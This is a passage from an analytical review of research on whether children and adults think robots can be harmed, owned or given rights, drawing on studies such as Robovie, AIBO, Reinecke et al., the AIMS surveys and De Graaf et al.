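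Perhaps the children were defending a character rather than a machine. Kahn and colleagues discuss a version of this objection from the psychologist Herbert Clark, who compares robots to characters in a play. Spectators can feel sorry for King Lear while knowing that the actor will go home after the performance. If the children thought of Robovie this way, their answers would be consistent, because putting Robovie in the closet was cruel to the character, while the question about ownership was about a piece of equipment.

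Kahn and colleagues reply that the children kept to their views throughout a long interview, even when the interviewer challenged them, and had also behaved socially towards Robovie. This isn't decisive, since a child can keep up a game for an hour. A 2010 study by Rachel Severson is better evidence because she asked about pretending directly. She showed 7- and 10-year-olds a robot dinosaur called Pleo and asked those who said it could feel whether they had to pretend this. The children acknowledged pretending about a stuffed dog but not about Pleo. Pleo is a different robot from Robovie, and most of the children in the Robovie study were older, but conscious pretence now seems unlikely to be the main explanation.

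### Autonomy and the sense of being owned

In 2016, the psychologists Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman asked what makes something seem impossible to own. They ran four experiments with adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read short stories in which somebody paid for or created a human, an alien, a robot or a human-like biological creation, and then judged whether the buyer or creator owned it.

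The experimenters mainly varied whether they described the entity as autonomous. Starmans (2023), in *Autonomy, the moral circle, and the limits of ownership*, explains that an autonomous entity could make its own decisions, resist other people's instructions and bear responsibility for its actions. Participants were less likely to say that somebody owned an autonomous entity, and this was true for all four kinds of entity. The experimenters also looked at intelligence, emotional capacity and self-awareness, but Starmans reports that only autonomy had a significant effect.

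This suggests that people object to hurting a robot largely because they think it has feelings, but that believing this does little to make them think it can't be owned. The interviews with children fit this account. Sixty percent of the children in the Robovie study said that Robovie had feelings, and those who attributed the most mental life to it generally scored high on the moral questions too. However, eight children scored high on the moral questions while attributing little mental life to Robovie. Also, failing to find an effect of emotional capacity doesn't prove that there is none.

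Participants were less likely to say that a person owned an entity if it was autonomous, but autonomy did not affect how morally acceptable they found paying for the entity and keeping it. Ownership and moral acceptability can also be separate in everyday life. For example, someone who unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle has done nothing wrong but does not own it.

The autonomy effect therefore can't directly explain Shen's results on ownership, because Shen's question was much closer to the judgment that autonomy left unchanged. The effect is more relevant to the Robovie study's question about whether a person "can" own the robot, if the children took this to be about what ownership allows rather than what shops sell.

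Robovie does not fit the autonomy account well. It contradicted an experimenter about where a coral came from and objected to going into the closet. At the end of the interview, 81 percent of the children rejected the suggestion that a person at a computer was controlling it. But only 14 percent said that nobody can own it.

However, a robot without an operator may still do only what it is programmed to do, and some children reasoned this way. One thought it was fine to sell Robovie because it had no will or mind of its own. Another thought Robovie didn't need to be paid because somebody could program it to love its subject. But Robovie's resistance impressed at least one child, who pointed out that maids usually take commands, whereas Robovie had struggled with the command to enter the closet. The study didn't include an obedient Robovie for comparison, so we can't tell from it how much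 difference the protests made.

Adults might judge this differently. No survey published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have included a direct question to adults about whether it is all right to own or sell a robot or an AI system. The 2016 experiments remain the closest evidence, but they are ten years old and used imaginary robots in very short stories. They show that a robot's autonomy can affect whether people think somebody owns it, but not how many adults today would object to buying one.

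### Boyer and Starmans on slavery

Psychologists disagree about why autonomy should matter, and their disagreement centres on why people cannot be property. In *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation*, Boyer (2022) attributes intuitions about ownership to two mental systems that evolved for other purposes. One deals with competition over resources, which is also found in many other species, and the other with cooperation for mutual benefit, including sharing and trade. Boyer argues that together they produce the sense that "this is hers", without a separate built-in idea of ownership.

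Boyer applies this to the abolition of slavery. In a passage Starmans quotes, he notes that defenders of slavery depicted enslaved people as essentially different from full human beings. Abolitionists succeeded by widening the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests count, without changing their idea of ownership. This suggests that people refuse to treat someone as property once they care enough about that person.

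Starmans objects that people's moral concern for a being doesn't determine whether they accept owning it. When researchers ask people how much moral standing various beings have, family and friends come first, followed by other people, animals and plants, with murderers and child molesters near the bottom. If moral concern determined what can be owned, people should find it more acceptable to own a murderer than a dog. Starmans also cites a poll in which about one in three British pet owners would choose their pet over their romantic partner. Those answers may partly reflect how the owners feel about their partners, but her argument doesn't depend on the poll.

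Starmans's own explanation draws on the philosopher John Locke, who argued that people own themselves. If an autonomous being already belongs to itself, a buyer can't acquire it by paying somebody else. In one of the 2016 experiments, which tested a consequence of this idea, participants were more likely to say that a buyer owned a man if the man had willingly sold himself. Starmans's explanation is that the sale respected his autonomy.

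Pets seem to be a sound objection to the claim that people cannot own what they care about. But Boyer could narrow the claim to beings that we see as possible partners in cooperation, since a murderer can make a bargain in a sense that a dog can't. His theory already includes a system for cooperation, and he discusses how expectations of cooperation shape who gets what again in his response to commentators, *Ownership psychology, its antecedents and consequences* (Boyer, 2023). This version would be fairly close to Starmans's view, however, because keeping a bargain requires the ability to make decisions and take responsibility for them.

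Friedman (2023), who worked with Starmans on the experiments, calls Boyer's wider theory ingenious but thinks it may predict the wrong intuitions and require too much mental effort. But these criticisms concern ownership in general, and Boyer could still be right about abolition even if he is wrong about the two systems.

Starmans agrees with him that abolition didn't require a new idea of ownership. She thinks people came to recognise that enslaved people had the same capacity for autonomy as anyone else. But slaveholders had plenty of evidence of this. Their own law held enslaved people responsible for crimes, and responsibility for one's actions is part of what "autonomous" meant in the 2016 experiments. Perhaps the law didn't reflect what slaveholders sincerely believed, or perhaps they had strong financial reasons not to draw the obvious conclusion. Either way, their example shows that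 seeing somebody as responsible doesn't reliably stop people from claiming to own them.

### Why the pet is still a hard case

Autonomy is a better explanation than moral concern for why people accept owning pets, but it is an imperfect one. A cat decides where to sleep and resists most instructions, but nobody blames it for its actions as they would blame a person. It has some of the abilities that make up autonomy and lacks others, so Starmans treats autonomy as a matter of degree.

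She also thinks that control over an animal matters, and cites her 2020 study with Espinosa. They asked children aged 4 to 7 about familiar animals such as bears and invented alien ones. The children were more likely to say that a homeowner owned the animal if the homeowner had put it in a cage. People also control their house cats, though more mildly, which may be why owning one seems so natural.

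In *The unjust power dynamics of pet ownership*, the philosophers Pepper and Healey object to owners' control over pets. They argue that even loving owners decide almost everything about their pets' lives, and that people breed and raise pets to depend on humans. If that is right, people have partly created the dependence that makes pets seem ownable. This doesn't refute Starmans, who explains how people judge ownership, not whether their judgments are just. But it suggests that accepting ownership because an animal or robot lacks autonomy can be circular. The point is even stronger for robots, because a manufacturer can decide whether a robot is able to refuse orders at all.

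Human infants have little autonomy, yet adults don't think that anyone can own them. Starmans says that modern adults, at least in Western societies, follow an overriding principle that nobody can own a person, however little autonomy that person has. The 2016 experiments support this to some extent, because participants were less likely to say that somebody owned a human than any of the other entities, even apart from the effect of autonomy. But if people follow this principle, autonomy explains less about why they reject owning humans, which is the case that started the debate. The principle doesn't cover robots, so autonomy may well matter more for them than for people.

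Young children don't seem to have learned yet that people can't be owned. When Starmans and Friedman asked 4- to 7-year-olds, the children said that parents own their children but teachers don't own their students. They made an exception for a girl who lived next door to her parents and made all her own decisions. A child who believes that her parents own her doesn't think that owners may do whatever they like. The participants in the Robovie study were older, but the coding manual's example of parents who "own" their child suggests that some of them had a similar idea.

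Adults can think of ownership in limited terms too. In *Ownership and Justice for Animals*, the political philosopher Cochrane argues that ownership doesn't include a right to absolute control and that it gives owners different rights in different contexts. In his view, a person can therefore own an animal while recognising its moral status, giving it meaningful rights and considering its interests equally. Cruelty laws already partly reflect this idea by limiting what owners can do to their dogs.

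Pepper and Healey would reply that even a well-treated animal has no control over its life. That is a serious objection to keeping pets, but it doesn't show that people who oppose cruelty and accept ownership are confused. They may care more about suffering than about self-determination, or think that a dog or robot has little use for self-determination.

Children in the Robovie interviews also seemed to have different kinds of ownership in mind. One described Robovie as a personal slave that would probably do whatever its owner wanted. Another said both no and yes to owning it, explaining that a person with some experience of Robovie would be taking it as a friend, not a slave. To tell such views apart, survey researchers would have to ask what an owner may do with a robot, such as lock it away or resell it against its protests.

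## Are children more protective of robots than adults are?

Children probably object more than adults do to mistreating robots, but there is stronger evidence that they attribute more feeling to robots. In Shen's study, adolescents were less protective of the robot than 8- and 9-year-olds were, especially when it came to experiments, and the 15-year-olds were the most sceptical group in the Robovie study. If the trend continues past adolescence, adults should be the least protective of all. But researchers have rarely asked children and adults the same questions, and the best-known comparison, on Sony's robot dog AIBO, uses interviews with children and posts on an internet forum.

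### What children and owners said about AIBO

In *Children's behavior toward and understanding of robotic and living dogs* (2009), Melson, Kahn and colleagues reported on 72 children in three age groups, from 7 to 15. Each child spent 45 minutes with the robot dog AIBO and 45 minutes with an Australian Shepherd. Across five questions about mistreatment, the figures for moral standing averaged 76 percent for AIBO and 86 percent for the live dog. Jarrett (2009) notes in *What do children make of robot dogs?* that the children were no more likely to approve of hitting AIBO than of hitting the live dog. Yet only 21 percent said that AIBO was alive.

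Children could have objected to throwing AIBO away because it was expensive or, as Shen adds, because their parents would be angry. In an earlier study, 80 preschool children were asked similar questions, and 63 percent of their answers gave AIBO moral standing. But the children reasoned much the same way about a stuffed dog, so such questions may reveal little about their attitudes to robots in particular.

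The preschoolers did treat the stuffed dog more roughly than AIBO, with 184 instances of throwing or rough handling compared with 39. This could show regard for the robot, but soft toys are made to survive such treatment, and a preschooler can presumably tell that a metal machine is different.

The evidence about adults is even harder to use. Friedman, Kahn and Hagman, in *Hardware companions?* (2003), collected 6,438 postings from AIBO forums. Kahn and colleagues' figure of just over 3,000 presumably covers only the postings about members' relationships with their robots. In twelve percent of postings, members affirmed that AIBO had moral standing, a category that included having rights, deserving respect and being open to blame. But one owner can write dozens of postings, so this percentage doesn't show how many owners held that view.

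Affection for AIBO was also much more common than explicit moral claims. One member, whom Kahn and colleagues quote as an example of companionship with a machine, wrote that he cared about his robot, Spaz, as a pal and counted it as part of his family. If asked, he would presumably have objected to someone kicking Spaz, so the drop from 76 percent to 12 percent may have little to do with age.

In *Children's perceptions of the moral worth of live agents, robots, and inanimate objects*, Sommer and colleagues (2019) asked 4- to 10-year-olds about a broader range of entities, including a child and a dog. The children thought that physically harming the dog was as wrong as harming the child, but that giving away a child was worse than giving away a dog. Children therefore distinguish between harming something and giving it away well before the ages that Shen studied. In *Developmental changes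 in perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2021) cite the study as evidence that children give robots an intermediate moral standing and care less about at least some robots as they grow older.

### A boy, a robot and a toy bear

The 2021 article was an early conference version. *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2025) reports the full research, which includes three experiments with 415 children in total and one with 156 adults. It is the best evidence on the question because one group of children and the adults answered the same questions.

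Those children were 4 to 13 years old, with an average age of 7.7. Each saw pictures of a boy called Matt pushing Drew to the ground and calling him a mean name. The experimenters randomly assigned each child to see Drew as a boy, a humanoid robot or a toy bear. They included the bear to show how children talk about a toy with a face. The children said whether each act hurt Drew and, if so, whether it hurt "a teeny bit", "a little bit" or "a lot". They also judged Drew's mental abilities, which the researchers divided into agency (self-control, memory, communication and planning) and experience (anger, fear, hunger and happiness).

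The adults were US residents on Mechanical Turk, with an average age of 34. The table gives mean ratings on a scale from 0 ("no") to 3 ("a lot").

| Judgment about Drew | Children: boy | Children: robot | Children: bear | Adults: boy | Adults: robot | Adults: bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Experience | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
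| Hurt by the attack | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The adults thought the robot could plan and remember but feel almost nothing. They rated the robot as no more hurt by the attack than the bear. The children's rating of how much the attack hurt the robot was more than three times as high as the adults' rating.

The robot's score of 2.40 was almost exactly halfway between the boy's and the bear's, and neither difference was statistically significant, though both came close. When the researchers compared only whether children said yes or no, and not how much, the three versions of Drew didn't differ. Reinecke and colleagues conclude that the children saw the human and the robot as suffering to a similar degree, and more than the bear, which is a generous reading of these results.

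Children rated the robot 1.64 points higher than adults did, but they also rated the bear 1.18 points higher. Most of the difference for the robot could therefore come from children's greater willingness in general to say that a character in a story got hurt.

Reinecke and colleagues take seriously the worry that the younger children were just pretending, because the bear did so well. In Severson's study of the robot dinosaur Pleo, by contrast, 7- to 10-year-olds credited a stuffed animal with very little. Perhaps a story about a bear with a name invites children to play along in a way that a plain question about a stuffed animal doesn't. If so, a story about a robot called Drew might do the same.

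The participants also said whether Matt should get in trouble. Children's average rating was 2.58 when he attacked the boy, 2.43 for the robot and 1.56 for the bear. Adults were more lenient when the victim wasn't human, but only by 0.37 points for the robot and 0.93 for the bear. This is surprising, since they thought the attack had hurt the robot slightly less than the bear. They evidently had some other reason to punish Matt for attacking a robot, and an obvious possible reason is that robots are expensive. Adults may think people who knock over a robot deserve punishment even if they don't believe it can suffer.

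### From age 5 to age 10

Thinking that a robot can be hurt is different from thinking that it's wrong to hurt it, so in their next experiment Reinecke and colleagues asked 148 children aged 5 to 10 whether it was "okay" or "not okay" for Matt to attack Drew. This time every child judged the boy, the robot and the bear.

On the same scale from 0 to 3, the children rated attacks on the robot as 0.31 points less wrong than attacks on the boy. The gap for the bear was 1.14 points. Both gaps widened with age, by 0.10 points for the robot and 0.13 for the bear. These coefficients appear to be per year of age, judging by their margins of error. Since the children's average age was 7.6, a straight line through the results gives the following gaps:

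| Attack judged less wrong than an attack on the boy by | At age 5 | At age 7.6 | Just before age 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Toy bear | 0.80 | 1.14 | 1.58 |

On this estimate, 5-year-olds hardly distinguish between attacking a boy and attacking a robot. The oldest children do, but they still rate the robot much closer to the boy than to the bear. But the slope is uncertain. Its 95 percent interval runs from 0.03 to 0.18 points a year, so the gap could have widened by about 0.2 to 1.1 points over six years.

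The conference version made the trend look much firmer than this. Its statistics would require more than 18,000 answers, but 152 children judging two attacks on each of three victims could have given only 912. It also described the distinction between the boy and the robot as "amplified" in children aged 7 to 9 compared with those aged 4 to 6. The t-values, which measure how clearly a difference stands out from random variation, were 3.69 for the older group and 2.24 for the younger. But t-values also grow with the number of children, and the older group was almost twice as large. Dividing each t-value by the square root of the group's size gives 0.41 for the older children and 0.34 for the younger ones, which is only a small difference. The sounder 2025 analysis still finds a decline, so there probably is one, but it seems gradual.

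No adults answered the "okay or not okay" question, so we don't know from this research how many would call the attack okay. Adults think an attack hurts a robot less than children think it does, and older children object to the attack somewhat less than younger ones. But adults' answers about punishing Matt suggest that many wouldn't call it okay.

### Would children give up a prize for a robot?

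A child can say that it's wrong to push a robot without giving anything up. So Reinecke and colleagues gave 151 children, again aged 5 to 10, four tokens each, which they could exchange for a prize or share with Drew. The children made this choice separately for a boy, a robot, a toy bear and a rock.

The researchers expected the boy to get the most, then the robot, then the bear and the rock. But the only significant differences were that the boy and the robot each got more than the rock, so the experiment doesn't show that children as a whole favoured the robot over the bear, or the boy over the robot.

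Relative to what they gave the boy, older children gave less than younger children to the robot, the bear and the rock. The decline for the robot was only just statistically significant, and it was about as large as the bear's and smaller than the rock's. This looks more like children learning not to give tokens to things that can't use them than like children changing their minds about robots.

Some children gave tokens to the rock, which is hard to explain as a moral judgment. The children were also choosing in front of an experimenter, whose presence may have made them more generous. I wouldn't put much weight on this experiment by itself, but it counts against the idea that young children distinguish sharply between robots and toys.

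### Why concern might fall with age

Reinecke and colleagues favour the explanation that older participants attribute less feeling to robots. In the experiment with the "okay" question, the gap between the experience participants attributed to the boy and to the robot grew by 0.34 points with each year of age, faster than the gap in agency (0.22). Children who attributed more experience to Drew were more likely to object to the attack, and experience predicted their objections better than agency did.

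The same pattern was stronger among adults. Their ratings of the robot's, bear's or boy's capacity for experience strongly predicted how much they thought the attack hurt, while their ratings of agency didn't. The adult result is less informative, though, because someone who has just said that Drew can't feel fear or anger has almost answered whether a mean name hurt him.

An article published by the World Economic Forum (2017) reports that younger children more often ascribed emotions and thoughts to the robot dog AIBO, but that children of all ages placed it in the moral domain. If moral concern depended only on attributed feeling, it should also have fallen with age. But the older children may have judged this way for other reasons, such as AIBO's price.

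Another possible explanation is that older children know more about machines. This is compatible with the first explanation, since learning how a robot works is a good reason to stop believing that it feels. It may also explain part of the measured decline in the feeling children attribute to robots, because the experiments with "okay" judgments and tokens measured experience with only two items, hunger and fear. A child who learns that robots don't eat will give a lower score for hunger but may still believe that a robot can be sad. Shen's review of earlier research found that by age 7 children mostly deny that robots have biological properties, while many still attribute psychological ones to them. For AIBO, the attribution rates were 22 percent for biological properties and 56 percent for psychological ones.

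General experience with technology didn't predict moral concern among Shen's participants, so it doesn't seem to be enough to change that concern. But using a phone every day teaches people very little about how it works. A better test would be to explain a robot's programming to some children but not others, then ask both groups whether it is wrong to hit the robot.

Shen suggests that adolescents are better at weighing a dramatic scene against the facts. That can't explain everything, since Reinecke and colleagues found a decline even with still pictures. Their results also didn't differ meaningfully between the push and the insult, although only the push was a visible physical harm.

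Alternatively, children may learn to put humans first as they grow up. Other research found that 5- to 9-year-olds prioritise saving humans over animals less than adults do, and Reinecke and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of robots. However, Neldner and colleagues (2018) found that among 4- to 10-year-olds, older children cared about a wider range of entities, including animals, than younger ones did. Both could be true if older children care about more kinds of beings but are also more willing to rank them. Reinecke and colleagues also raise the possibility that adults have a further motive to put humans first, which children lack, because they see AI as a threat to human interests.

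I think the best supported of these explanations is that children attribute less feeling to robots as they get older, probably because they learn more about machines. But the timing differs between studies. The decline in the experiments with Drew began before age 11, whereas support for Robovie persisted at 12 and was much lower at 15. Children may stay protective for longer when a robot talks back and says it is scared than when they see a picture of one.

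### Age or generation?

All these studies are cross-sectional, meaning they compared people of different ages at about the same time and didn't follow anyone as they grew up. A difference between 8-year-olds and 34-year-olds could mean that people lose their concern for robots as they mature, that people born later have more of it and will keep it, or both.

The adults in the experiment with Drew had mostly grown up before voice assistants. In *The minds of machines* (2023), Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 about Amazon's Alexa, the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and a humanoid robot. They describe present-day childhood as a "unique technological culture". Children who have talked to machines since they were toddlers may end up with different views from people who first did so as adults.

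The children and adults were also questioned under different conditions, which makes their answers harder to compare. The children spoke to an experimenter and got a small prize, while the adults completed an online questionnaire for 25 cents. The children may have wanted to seem kind in front of an adult, and the adults, who were paid so little, may not have spent long considering whether a cartoon robot has thoughts or feelings.

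The decline between ages 5 and 10 is better evidence that age itself matters, because those children were born only about six years apart and answered the same questions in the same experiment. Even so, a 5-year-old and a 10-year-old can have had quite different early experiences when technology changes quickly. The researchers also began collecting data before the COVID-19 pandemic and finished over Zoom, but they report that the results did not shift with the associated change in wording.

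This evidence doesn't show what children who grew up with chatbots think. The first three experiments were already in the 2021 conference version, a year before ChatGPT appeared, and all four used a robot with a humanlike body. Reinecke and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to AI in general.

To separate the effects of age and generation, researchers could interview the same people again years later, or repeat an old study with new children of the same age. If 9-year-olds in 2026 were much more protective of Robovie than 9-year-olds in the original study, age couldn't explain the difference. Splitting an adult poll into younger and older respondents doesn't separate the two effects, because those groups also differ in both age and generation.

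Researchers could now follow up with many of the original participants as adults. Shen's younger group are about 20, and the children who met AIBO are in their late twenties or thirties. Asking them the same questions again would show whether they had changed their minds, but not whether the cause was age or two decades of new technology.

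## Which protections and rights would adults give robots?

American adults are more willing to say that sentient AI would deserve respect than that it should have legal rights. In an international survey, adults also supported giving robots electricity and repairs more than giving them the vote. Both results resemble the answers of the children, who mostly thought that robots should be protected from harm but that people could own them. But the researchers asked adults about different things, so the answers can't be compared directly.

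### Respect and legal rights for sentient AI

The best national figures come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a donor-funded research group, has run in the United States since 2021. Most of its questions are about sentient AI, meaning systems that could have experiences that feel good or bad. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports the first results. A second report with the same title (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) covers the first wave after the release of ChatGPT. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) includes the third wave in a comparison of two ways of recruiting respondents.

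| Wave | Adults surveyed | Support a ban on developing sentient AI |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2021 | 1,232 | 58% |
| April–May 2023 | 1,169 | 62% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,099 | 66% |

A supplementary survey in 2023 brought the total for the first two years to 3,500 people. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another wave and supplement in 2025 but gives no results from them. For each main wave, the market research company Ipsos and other firms recruited people who matched the population on age, sex, region, race or ethnicity, education and income. The researchers weighted the answers to correct the remaining differences.

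In 2023, 71 percent agreed that sentient AI deserves to be treated with respect, but only 38 percent supported giving it legal rights. So at least roughly a third of people agreed that it deserves respect without supporting legal rights. This estimate is rough because the percentages exclude people who answered "no opinion", and their number can differ between questions. For the same reason, 38 percent isn't a share of all adults. If, say, a fifth of people had no opinion on legal rights, supporters would make up only about 30 percent of everyone surveyed.

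Both statements are vague. People can treat a flag or a corpse with respect without thinking that it can be wronged, although the word "sentient" makes it more likely that respondents were thinking of a moral duty to the robot. "Legal rights" could include anything from protection from cruelty to the right to vote. The 33-point gap therefore shows that people are more willing to endorse decent treatment than legal rights, but it does not show which legal rights they would refuse.

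In the 2024 wave, 17 percent of respondents believed that sentient robots or AIs already existed, 45 percent did not, and 38 percent weren't sure. The AIMS respondents only had to say what would follow if a machine had feelings, whereas Shen's participants had a particular machine in front of them and could decide for themselves whether it had any. The 71 percent is therefore not the share of Americans who think that the robots now on sale deserve respect.

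### What changed after ChatGPT

Pauketat describes moral concern for AI welfare as surprisingly high in 2021 and significantly higher in 2023. This is true of the questions about concern, but the 71 percent is not an example of the increase. Pauketat and colleagues report that belief in treating sentient AI with respect and support for welfare standards to protect sentient AI both fell slightly between the two waves. Neither decline was statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that these attitudes hardly changed.

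Only nine of the 93 comparisons between 2021 and 2023 showed a significant change after the researchers corrected for the false positives expected from so many comparisons. People felt more threatened by AI in 2023. They also attributed more mind to existing systems, particularly the ability to think analytically, and thought it more likely that sentient AI would arrive within 100 years. Moral concern increased significantly for animal-like companion robots. It also rose for other kinds of AI, including complex language algorithms, but by amounts that could be due to chance.

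The clearest increase after ChatGPT's arrival was for robot pets, which is a little odd. If talking to a chatbot had made people care about AI, we would expect the biggest change to be for language systems. Perhaps the publicity made people think about AI in general, and an animal-like robot was the easiest kind to feel sorry for.

The researchers asked about moral concern for eleven kinds of AI, from factory robots and video game characters to exact digital copies of human brains. Nearly every pair received significantly different ratings, but the kind of AI accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation. Knowing who was answering would therefore usually help predict a rating much more than knowing which AI was being rated. One exception to the differences between pairs was that AI personal assistants and exact digital copies of animals received ratings that were not clearly different.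 People who thought a perfect copy of a dog would feel whatever a dog feels should presumably have cared more about the copy than about the assistant.

Support for banning the development of sentient AI has increased more steadily, by eight points from 2021 to 2024. Each four-point step could be mostly chance, but the full rise is too large for that with samples of this size. It is ambiguous as evidence about robot rights, because people may support a ban either to spare machines from suffering or to protect humans from machines. The second motive fits the 2021 data better, since people who were more cautious about AI development tended to show less concern for future sentient AI. Pauketat and colleagues worry that growing fear of AI could reduce support for protecting it.

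### A different sample, a different public

In 2024 the researchers gave the same survey to 1,510 people on Prolific, which also supplied the participants for Banks's study. They used Prolific's "representative sample" option, but the responses differed significantly from those of the national sample on 82 percent of the questions. On Prolific, 57 percent of people supported the ban, compared with 66 percent in the national sample.

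The Prolific participants knew more about AI than the national sample but showed less moral concern for it. Sixty-four percent had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29 percent nationally, but only 11 percent believed that sentient AI already existed. Their average score for moral concern was 2.51, compared with 2.94 nationally. Demographic differences such as education and politics accounted for only about 4 percent of this gap in the researchers' model. Familiarity with AI does not seem to explain it either, because within the samples, people with more exposure to AI showed more moral concern.

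Pauketat and colleagues conclude that researchers can't easily adjust Prolific results to match the national ones. This should also make readers slightly less confident in the national sample, since matching a sample to the census evidently doesn't determine how much moral concern its respondents express.

The 71 percent and 38 percent figures may also both be too high. The national sample scored higher than the Prolific sample on all six indices the researchers compared, including moral concern for AI and the threat people saw in it. Americans outside Prolific may really be more sympathetic to AI and more afraid of it. But the national sample may also contain more people who tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, which would inflate both percentages. The difference between them is therefore more trustworthy than either figure alone.

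The national averages show less support than the figure for respect suggests. On seven-point scales, where 4 is the middle, the 2024 sample averaged 3.98 for the treatment of sentient AI, 3.81 for activism on its behalf and 4.82 for caution about developing it.

### Twenty rights to choose from

*Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks, 2022) covers a longer list of rights. Its survey had 439 participants: 200 from the United States and 97 from Europe, recruited through Mechanical Turk, and 142 from Asia, recruited through Prolific. The sample therefore isn't representative of any of the three places. When asked what a robot looks like, about 61 percent chose one of the two most humanlike pictures.

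Participants rated 20 statements of the form "Robots should have the right to..." on a scale from 1 to 7, according to how strongly they opposed or favoured each one. The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to rise and fall together. For example, if people who favour letting robots vote also tend to favour letting them stand for election, the method puts those two rights in the same set. Nineteen of the rights fell into two sets, and the pursuit of happiness fitted neither.

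| Set | Rights in the set | Mean support (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance rights | Receive updates and maintenance; access energy; not be abused; develop new capabilities; have a fair trial; store and process data | 5.02 |
| Sociopolitical rights | Vote; be elected; own property; copy themselves; cross borders; make their own decisions; receive fair wages; pursue robots' interests together; not be terminated indefinitely; enter contracts; shape their own biography; select and block their services; express themselves freely | 3.47 |

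De Graaf and colleagues call the first set "robot rights", which is confusing because all the rights in the study are for robots. "Maintenance rights" would describe most of them better. Anyone who wants a useful robot will want it to have electricity and software updates, just as a driver wants a car to have petrol. The researchers suspect that participants read some of these rights as operating requirements.

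The right not to be abused belongs to this set and is the item closest to the interviews about hitting. The researchers suggest that participants may have understood abuse as damage to somebody else's property, which would explain why their answers about it resembled their answers about maintenance. If so, the answers don't show that adults, like the children, want to protect robots from harm. It's also possible that participants saw all these rights as ways of looking after a robot, whether or not anyone owned it. Deciding between these explanations would require asking participants, as Shen did, for whose sake the act was wrong.

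De Graaf and colleagues also write that about 80 percent of people agree that robots should have updates and energy, process data and not be abused. But 79 percent of participants belonged to the two more favourable of the three groups the researchers identified, so the 80 percent figure may describe the size of those groups rather than the share who supported each right. The article gives averages for the two sets but no separate result for abuse, so protection from abuse could have more or less support than software updates.

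People's answers about a robot's right not to be terminated indefinitely correlated with their answers about voting and owning property, even though permanent destruction seems like the most serious harm one could do to a robot. Perhaps they thought that an owner must be free to scrap a machine, or took the statement to mean that a robot could refuse to be switched off. The researchers added "indefinitely" because a robot can start again after a temporary shutdown, but some participants may have missed that distinction.

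### The rights that got lost in translation

None of the 20 rights is a right not to be owned, sold or experimented on. The right to own property would let a robot own things but would not stop people from owning the robot. The omission is surprising because the researchers took most of their list from human rights documents that cover both subjects.

De Graaf and colleagues based the right not to be abused on Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty. That article bans torture, as well as medical or scientific experiments on people who haven't freely consented. The researchers changed "torture" to "abuse" but didn't include an item on experiments, or one on slavery, which Article 8 bans. They explain that they thought most of the remaining articles were either already covered or not applicable to robots. The survey therefore has no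 adult figures on experiments or slavery, which two more items would have provided.

A few existing items come close to these subjects. Letting a robot make its own decisions, choose its services and leave the country would leave its owner with very few rights over it. But a participant could oppose all three because they think robots have no wishes, without having thought about buying and selling. The table shows how much the main questions for adults differ from Shen's.

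| Question to adults | Nearest subject | Why it isn't a direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right to make its own decisions | Ownership | Someone could own a machine that makes many decisions |
| Right to select and block services | Ownership, consent | It concerns work, not sale |
| Right not to be abused | Harm, experimentation | An experiment needn't be abusive, and abuse may mean damage to property |
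| Right not to be terminated indefinitely | Shutdown | An owner could keep, sell or test the robot without destroying it |
| Right to receive updates | Reprogramming | A right to get updates is not a right to refuse them |
| Sentient AI deserves respect | Harm | People disagree about what respect rules out |
| Support for legal rights | Any of these | The question names no particular right |
| Ban on developing sentient AI | Experimentation | It concerns creating such systems, not how to treat them |

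The right to updates could even reduce a robot's freedom, since an update might alter its personality without its permission. Most people would object if somebody did this to them, even if it improved their performance, but for a robot it might be called maintenance. A participant who strongly favours this right could be thinking of the robot's interests, or could just want the manufacturer to fix faults.

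### Three kinds of respondent

De Graaf and colleagues sorted participants into three groups by their opinions on the rights and on 21 possible reasons for granting them. Some reasons concerned cognition, such as learning or using language. Others, which the researchers call "compassion" reasons, included pain, feelings and having a conscience. This table uses simplified group labels, and two participants don't appear in any group.

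| Mean rating (1–7) | Favourable (99 people) | Middle (245 people) | Sceptical (93 people) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for maintenance rights | 6.21 | 5.19 | 3.32 | 5.02 |
| Support for sociopolitical rights | 5.31 | 3.34 | 1.84 | 3.47 |
| Robots will have feelings | 3.97 | 2.53 | 1.65 | 2.67 |
| Robots will have cognitive abilities | 5.12 | 3.93 | 3.10 | 4.02 |
| Robots will interact well with the world | 6.35 | 5.75 | 5.23 | 5.77 |
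| Compassion is a convincing reason for rights | 5.96 | 4.90 | 2.47 | 4.62 |
| Cognition is a convincing reason for rights | 5.15 | 3.84 | 1.94 | 3.73 |

The researchers formed the groups from respondents' answers about rights, so the groups were bound to differ in their support for rights. Their differing expectations of robots are more informative. The favourable group expected more from robots in every respect, but even its members were, on average, just below the middle of the scale on whether robots would have feelings.

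The middle group, which contains over half of the participants, found compassion a fairly convincing reason to grant robots rights, with an average of 4.90. But they didn't expect robots to have the feelings that would make compassion relevant, and this factual belief seems to be the obstacle to their support. Many of them would presumably become more supportive if they came to believe that a robot could suffer.

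The sceptics doubted that robots would have feelings. They also rated compassion only 2.47 as a reason to grant rights, even though the question told them to suppose that robots had the relevant capacity. De Graaf and colleagues conclude that a broad consensus on robot rights first requires agreement about what robots will be able to think and feel. Such agreement might persuade much of the middle group, but the sceptics, about a fifth of the participants, would still disagree because they weren't convinced that even a feeling robot should have rights.

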